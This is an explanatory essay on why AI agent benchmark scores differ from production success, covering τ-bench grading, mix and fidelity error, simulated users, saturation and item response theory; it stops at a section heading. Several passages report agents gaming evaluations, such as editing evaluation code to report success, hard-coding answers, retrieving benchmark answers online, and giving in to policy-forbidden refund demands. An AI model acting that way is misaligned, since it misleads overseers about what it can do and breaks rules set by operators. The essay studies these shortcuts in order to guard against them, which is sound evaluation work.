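# Benchmark scores and production performance: matching an agent eval's difficulty to its real users

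## What an offline eval measures and what users experience

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a company database or a command line, over many steps to carry out a request. Before release, developers test agents mostly with offline evals, which are fixed sets of tasks with a grader, run apart from real use. The result is usually a pass rate, which is the share of tasks the grader marks as solved, with one attempt at each unless stated otherwise. A benchmark is an eval that its makers publish for others to run. Production is the agent's use by its real users, and online evaluation measures how the agent performs for them, either by controlled experiment or by scoring their sessions.

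An agent that passes 90% of its eval tasks often succeeds for fewer than 90% of its users in production. The tasks may be easier than what users ask for, or worded more clearly. A harder eval does not necessarily fix this, because its tasks may be hard in ways that users never encounter. Both problems are easier to see by following one task from start to finish.

### From request to grade

The vocabulary here largely follows Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. It contains a request and takes place in an environment, meaning the files, databases or websites that the agent can read and change. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, context and instructions. The grader is the logic that scores the result, and it may be ordinary code, another language model or a person. The guide also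 distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent can write "Your flight has been booked" in the transcript even though the database holds no reservation.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains customer-service tasks that include all these parts. Its retail environment is an invented online shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. In one task, the simulated user is a language model playing a customer named Mei Davis, following an instruction that the agent never sees. Mei wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. In the instruction, she is also in debt, sad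 and "very brief".

The agent starts with a policy document and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei cannot have both. The agent has to find this rule, look up the order, work out the two amounts, tell her, and file the return once she confirms.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct final version. The only change must be the return of the bottle, refunded to her credit card. The program also searches the agent's messages for "54.04", the price of the bottle, and "41.64", the saving from the exchange. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

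This is a good grader by most standards because it is quick and objective, and it lets the agent run the conversation as it likes. But Yao and colleagues point out that a pass may not be sufficient for real success. An agent could break the policy by filing the return without asking Mei to confirm, and the database would look the same.

The request is also more fully specified than it looks. Grading requires exactly one correct final database, so the instruction must settle every choice that affects it, including the payment method. Yao and colleagues ran drafts of each task with an agent, read the transcripts and rewrote the instruction until they were certain that no ambiguity remained. Anthropic similarly advises eval writers that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a task. This is sound practice for grading, but it removes an ordinary difficulty of serving customers,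 who do not always know what they want or mention everything that matters.

Graders can also fail agents that did good work. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) audited the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench and found errors in 25 of them, including answer keys that contradicted the airline's own policy. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. These scores count a task as solved only if the agent succeeded on all five attempts, a much stricter standard than a single pass. Developers have since revised the benchmark, but *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart, reports that some invalid tasks remain. Even a sound answer key can miss a good answer. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in a successor benchmark that Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing after it found a policy loophole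 that served the customer better than the expected solution.

A pass rate also depends on both the model and the harness. *AlphaEval* (2026), a set of 94 tasks based on companies' production requirements, scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 64.41 out of 100 in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and 53.45 in OpenAI's, Codex. A team that tests a model in one harness and ships it in another has not tested its product. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) reports that the difference between the test setup and the user's can be large in coding. Most benchmark harnesses give the model little more than a repository and a description of the problem. A working developer may have a dozen extensions competing for the model's attention, a private code library the model has never seen, and a file of team rules that overrides its default behavior.

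### What counts as success in production

Production tasks have no answer key, so someone has to define success. It could mean that the agent completed the task, that the user accepted the result, that the user kept the work, or that the agent did no harm in the process. These definitions can give very different success rates for the same agent.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare chance to compare measured success with users' experience. It draws on almost 18,000 sessions between coding agents and open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. A language model rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions received 50 or more. But in the sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent or pushed back against its output on 50.2% of prompts. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into users' commits, the saved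 changes to a project. An automatic security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines where the agent had written virtually all the committed code, compared with 0.12 where humans had written all of it.

None of these figures is a definitive production success rate. A correction halfway through a session may be normal collaboration, and discarded code may have been a useful draft. Users kept more of the agent's code (65.0%) in the sessions where it wrote nearly everything, but Baumann and colleagues caution that this may reflect either better output or less scrutiny. The ratings also cover only logged sessions. If abandoned sessions missing from the logs made up 10% of all sessions and scored zero, the mean rating would drop from 73.2 to 65.9. Developers who volunteer their logs are also early adopters, so other users' figures could differ.

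Companies that run agents choose measures that suit their product. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two used at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. The first, "Keep Rate", is the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. For the second, a language model reads the user's next message to judge whether the agent did its job, which is likely if the user moves on to the next feature and unlikely if they paste in an error report. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving a production customer support agent, uses customer satisfaction as its main live measure and treats the rate of handoffs to human staff as secondary, because a handoff is sometimes the right answer.

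Harm needs its own measure because a pass-or-fail result can hide it. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the project. Each counts as one failed task. They also found that in τ-bench airline tasks where simulated customers press for refunds or upgrades that the policy forbids, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the two models had roughly equal overall scores. The ratio is rough because it comes from only 13 tasks. Still, an airline whose customers argue more often than the simulated ones would plausibly see a difference between the two models that the overall scores don't show.

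### Why teams test offline, and for what

Measuring production directly is slow, and it makes customers the test subjects. The standard method is an A/B test, in which some users get one version of the agent and others get another over the same period. Anthropic says this takes days or weeks, given enough traffic, and it covers only changes the team has already deployed. A team can run an offline eval on thousands of tasks after every code change and repeat it later on the same tasks, without exposing customers to the agent's failures. Heule and Katz value their own offline suite, CursorBench, because it is fast and standardized, but they acknowledge that even the best benchmarks only approximate real use. Many teams therefore run offline evals first and then test in production. Under the *CARE* procedure, for instance, a new version must pass offline evaluation before it serves any live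 traffic.

"Testing an agent" covers at least four different jobs, however, and each calls for a different choice of tasks.

*Comparing agents* requires tasks on which the agents differ, so Microsoft advises against tasks that every model passes and tasks that every model fails. The pass rate itself hardly matters here, provided that the agent that is better for users also scores higher on the eval. Microsoft suggests that five to ten scenarios are enough to start with. That seems optimistic unless the differences between agents are large, because with ten tasks a single lucky pass raises the score by ten percentage points.

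*Catching regressions* means checking that a new version still does what the old one did. The eval should use tasks the agent already handles, and Anthropic recommends a pass rate of nearly 100%, so that any drop is a warning. A saturated eval, one that has become too easy to rank the best agents, can still catch regressions well.

*Forecasting* means estimating how often the agent will succeed, or misbehave, once people are using it. It requires a representative set of tasks, drawn from production so that each kind appears with a known probability. Routine requests belong in the set, even when every agent passes them, because they are part of what users will experience. The wording, tools and grading must also resemble production.

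*Stress-testing* looks for rare and serious failures, so it deliberately over-represents the situations that might cause them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, observe that AI companies generally use the same difficult prompts in their safety evals to try both to find these failures and to characterize how often misbehavior will occur in use. The prompts suit the first purpose but are a poor basis for the second, because evaluators picked them for their likelihood of causing failures. OpenAI, where Williams and colleagues work, warns of this in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card says that the company built its main set of safety conversations around cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally, and that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

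A representative set cannot replace a stress test either. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including a case.

### Difficulty and representativeness

Difficult tasks are more useful for comparing and stress-testing agents, and representative tasks are more useful for forecasting how agents will perform in production. Difficulty is how often agents fail, so it depends on the agents and declines as they improve. Representativeness is how closely the eval matches production, both in its task mix (the share of each type of task) and in the details of each task. An eval can be both difficult and representative, only one of the two, or neither, and there are examples in coding and web research.

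Some tasks are both easy and representative of what users ask for. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, 12.6% of prompts concerned git, the tool that programmers use to record changes. A request to commit finished work is among the simplest an agent gets, and users make such requests often. An eval designer looking for hard tasks would exclude them.

A task can also be hard because it is realistic. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes a CursorBench task that consists of a pasted error report and the single word "fix". The agent must infer what the user wants, find the cause and check its repair. In another task, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the agent has to decide whether to accept that diagnosis. Cursor built CursorBench after its staff noticed that public benchmark scores no longer matched developers' reception of new models.

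The coding benchmark SWE-bench is closer to easy and unrepresentative, at least for current agents. Each task gives the agent an issue from a popular open-source project and a snapshot of its code, and the project's tests are used to grade the fix. Leading models pass more than 80% of the tasks in its Verified version. But the issues contain more information than people usually include in a request. *RealSWE* (2026) replaced the original problem statements with sparse, realistic requests, and every model tested solved fewer of the problems.

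BrowseComp tests web research with questions designed so that the answers are very hard to find but easy to verify. Such questions are convenient to grade and test persistence well, but they are probably unrepresentative, because few people use a research assistant that way. An eval can also be hard because it has defects. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

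Suppose a team finds its eval too easy and replaces half of the tasks. Either one-word bug reports from its own users or search puzzles would make the eval harder, but the bug reports would make it more like production and the puzzles would make it less so. The pass rate would fall either way, so the team couldn't tell from the drop alone whether the eval had moved closer to production.

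## How a high score and a low production success rate can both be true

A team needs to know why the eval and production success rates differ to tell whether new tasks have brought the eval closer to production. Part of the difference is mix error, which occurs when the eval and production contain different proportions of each task type. The rest is fidelity error, which occurs when the agent succeeds at a different rate on tasks of the same type because the eval's requests, users, tools or grading differ from real use.

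### Splitting the gap

Suppose a customer-service agent receives three types of request. Routine requests are short and clear, ambiguous requests leave out something the agent needs to know, and long requests take many steps. The figures in this example are invented.

| Type of request | Share of eval | Share of production | Success in eval | Success in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 40% | 95% | 90% |
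| Ambiguous | 5% | 35% | 50% | 40% |
| Long | 5% | 25% | 30% | 25% |

The eval score is the average of the eval success rates, weighted by the eval mix: 0.90 × 95 + 0.05 × 50 + 0.05 × 30 = 89.5%. The same calculation with the production columns gives 56.25%. Both numbers are correct, and they are 33.25 points apart.

If the agent's success rates stayed the same as in the eval and only the mix changed to match production, it would score 63%. The drop from 89.5% to 63% is the mix error (26.5 points), and the further drop to 56.25% is the fidelity error (6.75 points).

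In general, for each task type k, let qₖ be its share of the eval and pₖ its share of production. Let bₖ be the agent's success rate on that type in the eval, and sₖ its success rate in production. The eval score is Σ qₖbₖ and production success is Σ pₖsₖ. Adding and subtracting Σ pₖbₖ gives:

eval score − production success = Σ (qₖ − pₖ) bₖ + Σ pₖ (bₖ − sₖ)

The left sum is the mix error, and the right sum is the fidelity error. The formula also works for misbehavior if bₖ and sₖ are rates of misbehavior. Researchers at OpenAI have measured a similar split in their forecasts.

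In the example, a team that removed all the fidelity error but kept the eval's proportions would lower the score from 89.5% to 84.25%, closing 5.25 points of the gap. Correcting the proportions would close more of it, and the team could do this without writing new tasks, by weighting each type's pass rate by its share of production.

Demographers make the same kind of calculation when they compare death rates. A town with many old residents can have a higher death rate than its neighbor even if its death rate is lower at every age. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing the difference between two such rates into a part due to the mix of groups in each population and a part due to the rates within those groups. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) points out that the method needs only each group's share and rate, not records of individuals.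 A company could therefore use summary counts to divide the gap between its benchmark score and its production success rate, although someone would still have to judge enough real sessions of each type to estimate that type's success rate.

There is more than one way to make this split. The formula above multiplies the differences in mix by the eval's success rates. Using production's success rates instead gives 28 points of mix error and 5.25 of fidelity error. Kitagawa averaged the two sets of weights, which gives 27.25 and 6 here, and also developed a version with a separate term for the interaction. The choice hardly matters in this example, but it matters more when fidelity error is concentrated in the types that the eval under-represents.

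The result also depends on how finely the team divides its tasks. If ambiguous requests in production are vaguer than those in the eval, the difference counts as fidelity error. If the team splits ambiguous requests into "slightly vague" and "very vague", some of that difference counts as mix error instead. If production contains a type of request that the eval lacks, bₖ has no value and the formula can't be used.

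*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) deals with the same problem in conventional prediction models. In its example, a model that predicts employment from census data is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The paper compares the two states on the kinds of people common in both, and separately measures the loss on people who are rare or absent in the West Virginia data. Reweighting the old data may help if Maryland just has more of the people for whom the model already did badly, but the team probably needs new data if people with the same characteristics are more or less likely to be employed there.

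A benchmark that covers every type of task still has mix error if it weights each type equally. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) analyzes a formal model in which tasks fall into regions of different sizes and the AI is less reliable in the larger ones. Users' tasks fall in large regions more often, but a benchmark that averages over regions gives each the same weight. In the model's baseline case, the average error variance for users is twice the benchmark's, though this factor depends on the assumed region sizes. If an agent did best on its most common tasks instead, the equal-weight benchmark would underestimate its reliability for users.

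### Where fidelity error comes from

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a gap in language models' accuracy at identifying medical conditions. The models were 95% accurate when given a complete description written by doctors, but 34% accurate when people consulted them in a randomized trial.

Raman and colleagues changed one condition at a time. Replacing the doctors' descriptions with ones written by patients lowered accuracy from 95% to 83%, and then allowing a conversation of several turns lowered it to 64%. They attribute the remaining 30 points to factors outside the conversation, chiefly that a person made the final decision instead of the model. They therefore think a better benchmark could close only about half of the gap, and that the rest requires experiments with people. The 30 points are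 a remainder, so they include anything else that differed between the tests and the trial. The 12 points for patients' wording and the 19 for conversation would also have been different if the researchers had made the changes in another order.

Clear requests are thus one source of fidelity error, as *RealSWE* also found when it replaced detailed coding problems with sparse ones. Cooperative users are another source. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench, with the same 165 tasks and the same agent as the simulated customers. The agent passed 63.6% of the tasks with people, and more with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, up to 77.8%. Simulated customers tended to supply their details at once and stay polite when the agent made mistakes. Since the tasks were the same,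 none of this difference is mix error.

Evals also tend to use clean data. Medical licensing exams provide all the relevant facts at the start, and Raman and colleagues cite a study in which models did up to 15% worse when they had to diagnose patients from a real hospital dataset. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring what Matters* that math competition questions for students without calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on them does not predict how a model will handle large, awkward numbers.

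Simulated tools and websites can make the score too high or too low. A test database that never goes down hides the failures that an outage would cause. But a test environment can also have problems that the real one doesn't. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) notes that in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, limits on how often agents could contact the sites prevented them from completing tasks. Kirgis and colleagues report that adding missing tools frequently improves performance by more than 10%. Users whose product already has those tools would get better results than the score implies.

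Graders also make mistakes in both directions, passing wrong answers and failing right ones. CyberGym tests whether agents can write an input that triggers a known flaw in a program, but its usual check can accept an input that triggers a different flaw. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) applied a stricter check that required the input to trigger the intended flaw. The pass rate fell from 90.0% to 86.3% on the 1,169 tasks whose materials were consistent, and from 63.6% to 34.5% on 110 tasks whose materials were inconsistent. Whether the original grader was too lenient depends on the purpose of the test. In one version, the agent sees a description of the flaw but not the crash report that identifies it, so triggering another flaw that fits the description can be a reasonable answer.

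Contamination occurs when an eval's tasks or answers appear in a model's training data. The model may then recall solutions it could not have worked out, which raises its score but doesn't help it with users' new problems. Bean and colleagues warn that benchmarks that reuse old questions run a higher risk of contamination. Agents with web access can also find answers during the test. Kirgis and colleagues list cybersecurity agents that found solutions to hacking challenges in blog posts, and web agents that navigated to the benchmark's own dataset.

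### Right by accident

An eval's score can match the production success rate even when its requests are unrepresentative, because mix error and fidelity error can have opposite signs and cancel out. Suppose the team in the example switches to a harder eval, with 30% routine, 35% ambiguous and 35% long requests, and the success rates for each type stay at 95%, 50% and 30%. The score is now 56.5%, close to the production success rate of 56.25%. But the mix is harder than in production, which lowers the score by 6.5 points, and the requests within each type are still too easy, which raises it by 6.75 points.

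The team might reasonably conclude that its eval was accurate. If it then made the requests realistic, the score would fall to 49.75%, and the forecast would be worse even though the eval had improved.

Errors from a single source, such as simulated customers, can also partly cancel out in an average. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They set the levels by how many of five runs GPT-4o had solved with a simulated customer, from none to all five, so its average success rate in simulation was 50% by design. When American participants played the customers, the average was 45.2%, less than five points lower, but the differences at each level averaged 15.1 points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved in simulation and 39.0% of the time on tasks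 it had solved in three of the five simulated runs.

The example still shows that a matching average is weak evidence, although chance, rather than the simulated users, probably explains part of that pattern. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so it would have solved some of the "never solved" tasks on another attempt with the same simulator.

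Grading errors can cancel as well. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that the grader failed to be successes, and 33% of those it passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. With a pass rate of 63.6%, those figures imply that people would call about 68% of conversations successful, which is close to the grader's total. But the grader and the people would disagree about nearly half of the individual conversations. (The people were not always right, of course. A customer may be delighted with a refund that the policy forbids.)

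*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes a different model, in which losses multiply. If an eval preserves 70% of the valid signal when its tasks are written, 80% when it simulates users and 75% when it grades, it retains at most 42% overall. Caban presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem, and some of the quantities are hard to measure. The model is compatible with the formula above, in which errors add up and may cancel, because the formula concerns the average level of success, while Caban's model concerns how much the results reveal about what the eval is supposed to measure. An eval can get the average nearly right and still be a poor guide to which attempts succeeded, as the conversations graded by Zhou and colleagues illustrate.

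### Users bring harder work to better agents

An eval that matches production today may not match it in six months, because people change what they ask for. As they learn what an agent can do, they give it larger tasks and stop checking whether it can handle small ones.

In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), Johnston, Holtz and colleagues used an automated classifier to estimate how long each request to Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request that would take an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. For requests of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

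These figures are shares of users, not requests, and a user who sends more requests is more likely to send at least one long one. The user base also grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest outside software development, so the later figures cover a partly different group of people. Even so, an eval built to match December's requests would probably have had too few long tasks by May.

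An agent's overall success rate can fall even as the agent improves, if users start bringing it harder requests. In the earlier example with three types of request, a new version of the agent might raise production success from 90% to 95% on routine requests, from 40% to 50% on ambiguous ones and from 25% to 35% on long ones. If the mix of requests stayed the same, overall success would rise from 56.25% to 64.25%. But if users responded by bringing more difficult work, the mix might shift to 25% routine, 40% ambiguous and 35% long. Overall success would then be 56%, slightly lower than before despite the improvement on every type, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

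Some evidence suggests that more capable users have this effect. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used language models to annotate about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025. The most skilled users brought tasks with an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. Signs of failure appeared in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users' conversations. Yet the most skilled users were more likely to succeed at complex tasks.

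Some of that difference arises because failures are easier to see in skilled users' transcripts. Skilled users push back when an answer is wrong, whereas the least skilled often accept it and leave. The study also compares different people rather than following the same people as they learn, and the models were chatbots that are now old. Still, it suggests that a company's failure rate could rise if it attracted more expert users, even if the agent didn't change, and could fall with an influx of beginners making simple requests.

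An A/B test largely avoids the problem because both versions of the agent serve similar users in the same weeks, though it can miss changes in behavior that take longer than the test. The problem can still affect comparisons between this year's production success rate and last year's, or between two companies' agents.

### When the ranking survives

A team that only wants to choose the better of two agents can tolerate a large gap between eval score and production success rate if the gap is similar for both agents. The agent with the higher eval score also does better in production if its lead on the eval is larger than the difference between the two gaps.

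Two agents are certain to rank the same way on the eval and in production if one is better on every type of task and both lose the same amount to fidelity error. The mix of tasks then affects only the size of the lead. The ranking can reverse when each agent is better at some type of task. Suppose the agent in the example, with success rates of 95%, 50% and 30%, is compared with one that achieves 90%, 60% and 45%. On the original eval, where 90% of requests are routine, the first agent wins by 89.5% to 86.25%. On the production mix, the second wins by 68.25% to 63%, even with no fidelity error. If a team publishes or records only the overall scores, nobody can predict this reversal from them.

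Fidelity error can also differ between agents. One agent may be good at asking for missing information, which hardly matters when simulated customers volunteer everything. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, found two models that scored about the same on τ-bench but differed greatly in how often they gave in to persistent customers. Test conditions can change how agents rank, too. Kirgis and colleagues note that when an eval stops attempts at a time limit, small differences in efficiency can cause large differences in score. A slow but careful agent might rank last on such an eval even though users who are happy to wait would prefer it.

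A ranking is most trustworthy when the leader is ahead on each important type of task and stays ahead when the simulated user or harness changes. Zhou and colleagues also recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking stays the same.

### Construct and external validity

Psychologists faced these problems long before AI, since they cannot observe a trait such as personality directly and have to infer it from a test. They call the trait a construct. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures its intended construct. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl formalized the idea, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies it to AI benchmarks. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% presented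 evidence of construct validity.

Such evidence comes in several forms. Content validity concerns whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the construct. The eval in the example would have poor content validity as a test of customer service, because only 10% of its requests are ambiguous or long. Predictive validity concerns whether the score predicts later performance, which is what a forecast of production needs. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if its results do not track those of tests of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the last two ideas to examine 56 benchmarks. But agreement between benchmarks is weak evidence about production, because the benchmarks may all use the same tidy requests and patient users.

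Researchers also distinguish internal from external validity. Kirgis and colleagues use the first term for the step from score to capability, and the second for the step from capability to real-world usefulness. A faulty answer key damages internal validity because the score misrepresents what the agent can do even in the test. Unrealistically patient customers damage external validity because an agent that can serve them may not be able to serve others. Mix error mostly affects external validity.

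The boundary depends on what the eval's makers claim it measures. Kirgis and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test that stops agents after a small number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. This limit is an internal flaw if the test is supposed to measure an agent's general ability to carry out attacks. If the test is supposed to measure what the agent can do within that limit, the score is internally sound, but it is still unclear whether real attackers would accept the same limit.

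### What happens when the eval becomes the target

An eval's validity can also decline with use. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." An eval score that once tracked production performance may stop doing so after developers have spent months trying to raise the score.

This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose the team in the example can raise success on either routine requests by 4 points or ambiguous requests by 10, and that either gain would carry over fully to production. Improving routine requests would add 3.6 points to the eval score and 1.6 to production success, while improving ambiguous requests would add 0.5 to the score and 3.5 to production success. A team judged by its eval score would choose to improve routine requests, even though that would help its users less.

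Picking the best-scoring version of an agent also inflates the reported score. Suppose developers test 20 versions on 100 tasks, and every version has a true success rate of 60%. If chance affects each version independently, the best score will typically be about 69%, but the winning version should still succeed on only about 60% of new tasks. The effect is usually smaller in practice because similar versions tend to pass and fail the same tasks, but it grows with the number of versions tried.

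Optimization can also reward shortcuts that exist only in the test. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that found future versions of the code in a project's history, returned hard-coded answers, or modified the evaluation code to report success. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) identified 24 tasks in the AutoLab benchmark that an agent could score on without doing the intended work. Several agents completed such tasks honestly, but a later agent, or the same one after more training against the score, might take the shortcut. The paper therefore recommends removing the shortcuts whether or not any agent has used them, by keeping the grader's files out of reach, generating new secret test inputs for every run, and preventing one attempt from leaving information for the next. It also recommends a new audit whenever the task, grader or harness changes.

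These repairs protect the grader, but they would not have changed the decision to work on routine requests, because there the agent did the intended work and the grader scored it correctly. The incentive to focus on routine requests came from the eval's mix of tasks. A team can correct that mix only by finding out what its users ask for and updating the eval as their requests change.

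## What a harder eval gains and what it loses

Many teams make an eval harder when the agents they want to compare all score close to 100%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models score near the best result so far and differ by no more than chance would explain. The paper judged nearly half of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks to be saturated. Older benchmarks were saturated more often and expert-curated ones lasted longer, but keeping the test questions private made little difference.

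The "nearly half" figure depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated chance variation. They replaced the number of test questions with its square root to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the analysis. This treats a 500-question benchmark as if it had about 22 questions, so the standard error of an 80% score (the typical size of its chance error) is 8.5 points instead of 1.8. When they used the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five.

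Saturation may simply mean that models can now do the task, but it is a problem for a team that has to choose between them. Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents* describes how leading models clustered near perfect scores on early versions of CRMAgentBench, which tests agents on customer-records software. The benchmark's developers added a tier of hard tasks, on which the strongest model scored 66%, compared with 96% on the easy ones. The lower score leaves more room for differences between models to appear, but it is not necessarily a better estimate of how often the agent would succeed for a customer.

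### Which tasks separate agents best

Item response theory, which exam designers use to analyze test questions, explains why easy tasks separate agents badly. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b on the same scale. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the two-parameter version of the model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P, the chance of success, is 50% when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100% as ability rises further above it. The discrimination parameter, a, sets how steeply P rises with ability. To apply the model to AI, researchers treat each agent as a test-taker and each task as a question.

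Suppose two agents pass 95% and 97% of 200 easy tasks. The standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so the gap is 1.0 standard error, and chance alone often produces a gap that large. If a is 1 and all the tasks are equally difficult, the better agent's odds of success are 1.7 times as high: 32 to 1 instead of 19 to 1.

Suppose the team switches to 200 harder tasks, and the weaker agent passes 40% of them. Its odds of passing are 2 to 3, and multiplying them by the same 1.7 gives the better agent a pass rate of 53.2%. The gap is now 13.2 points, or 2.7 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. The team would need about 1,350 of the easy tasks to separate the agents equally well.

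*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives the information that a task provides about an agent's ability as a²P(1 − P), where P is the agent's chance of passing the task and a is how sharply the task separates stronger agents from weaker ones. For a given a, this information is highest when P is 50% and falls to about a fifth of that when P is 95% or 5%. Making tasks harder therefore makes them more informative only until about half of the attempts pass.

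The information a task provides also depends on the square of its discrimination, a, so doubling a quadruples the information. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted the model to eight benchmarks and found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each. A middling pass rate therefore doesn't guarantee a useful task. For example, if a faulty grader passes half of all attempts at random, P is 50% but a is zero, so the task provides no information about the agents.

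In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) applied the theory to eight agent benchmarks by keeping only tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70% among earlier agents. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven of them. The eighth, SciCode, had only four such tasks out of 65, too few for the method. The remaining tasks ranked new agents in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.82, and subsets of the hardest tasks only 0.64, because so few agents solved them. Subsets of the easiest tasks did almost as well as the 30% to 70% range, at 0.89. On half of the benchmarks, most tasks were so hard that the easiest ones were largely the same tasks as those in that range.

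Ndzomga also found that a subset of tasks predicts rankings much better than it predicts scores. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the average rank correlation stayed at 0.90 or above however the agents were split between those used to choose the tasks and those used to test the subset. Score predictions were less stable. Their R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average score, fell from 0.90 when a single agent was held out to 0.65 when every agent with a particular harness was held out. Ndzomga therefore advises teams that use subsets to report rankings instead of scores.

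Ndzomga checked these rankings only against the full benchmark's own ranking. Ndzomga also argues that rankings measure real capability more reliably than scores do, because the order stays the same if a benchmark shifts or stretches every agent's score in the same way. But a benchmark can favor one agent over another, which may change the order.

In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) show that selecting tasks by difficulty can make estimates of an agent's success rate less accurate. They used 20% of the tasks in each of ten agent benchmarks to estimate agents' pass rates on the full benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a random sample had a median error of 3.3 percentage points. Choosing the tasks with pass rates closest to 50% raised the error to 12.6 points, and using a language model to pick the hardest-looking tasks raised it to 25.8. But the language model's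 selection exposed more failures. Agents typically failed 53 of its 100 tasks, compared with 27 in a random sample of the same size. An engineer looking for bugs to fix would therefore prefer the harder tasks, while a random sample would be more useful to a manager deciding whether the agent is ready for customers.

### How a harder eval can pick the wrong agent

The invented customer-service agent from earlier, now called agent A, succeeds on 95% of routine requests, 50% of ambiguous ones and 30% of long ones. A rival, agent B, succeeds on 85%, 60% and 50%. In this example, these rates are the same in the eval and in production, so there is no fidelity error.

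| Task mix | Routine | Ambiguous | Long | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard eval | 10% | 30% | 60% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| Earlier example's production mix | 40% | 35% | 25% | 63% | 67.5% |
| Product with mostly routine requests | 80% | 15% | 5% | 85% | 79.5% |

B scores 14 points higher on the hard eval. B is the better choice for the product in the earlier example, but A succeeds more often on the product with mostly routine requests. With these success rates, A is better whenever the share of routine requests exceeds the share of ambiguous requests plus twice the share of long ones. Adding tasks to the eval in the same proportions would only make the team more confident in B.

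The score itself is even less useful than the ranking. Agent A scores 42.5%, but its production success could be anywhere from 30% to 95%, depending on what users ask for. The hard eval is also bad at catching regressions on routine requests. If a new version of A dropped from 95% to 90% on those requests, its hard eval score would fall by half a point, while its production success in the mostly routine product would fall by four points.

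Scores also become hard to compare over time if the team keeps replacing tasks that agents have learned to solve. An agent could score 50% every quarter and still improve greatly. The team would have to run old and new agents on the same tasks to see the improvement.

### Tasks that an earlier model failed

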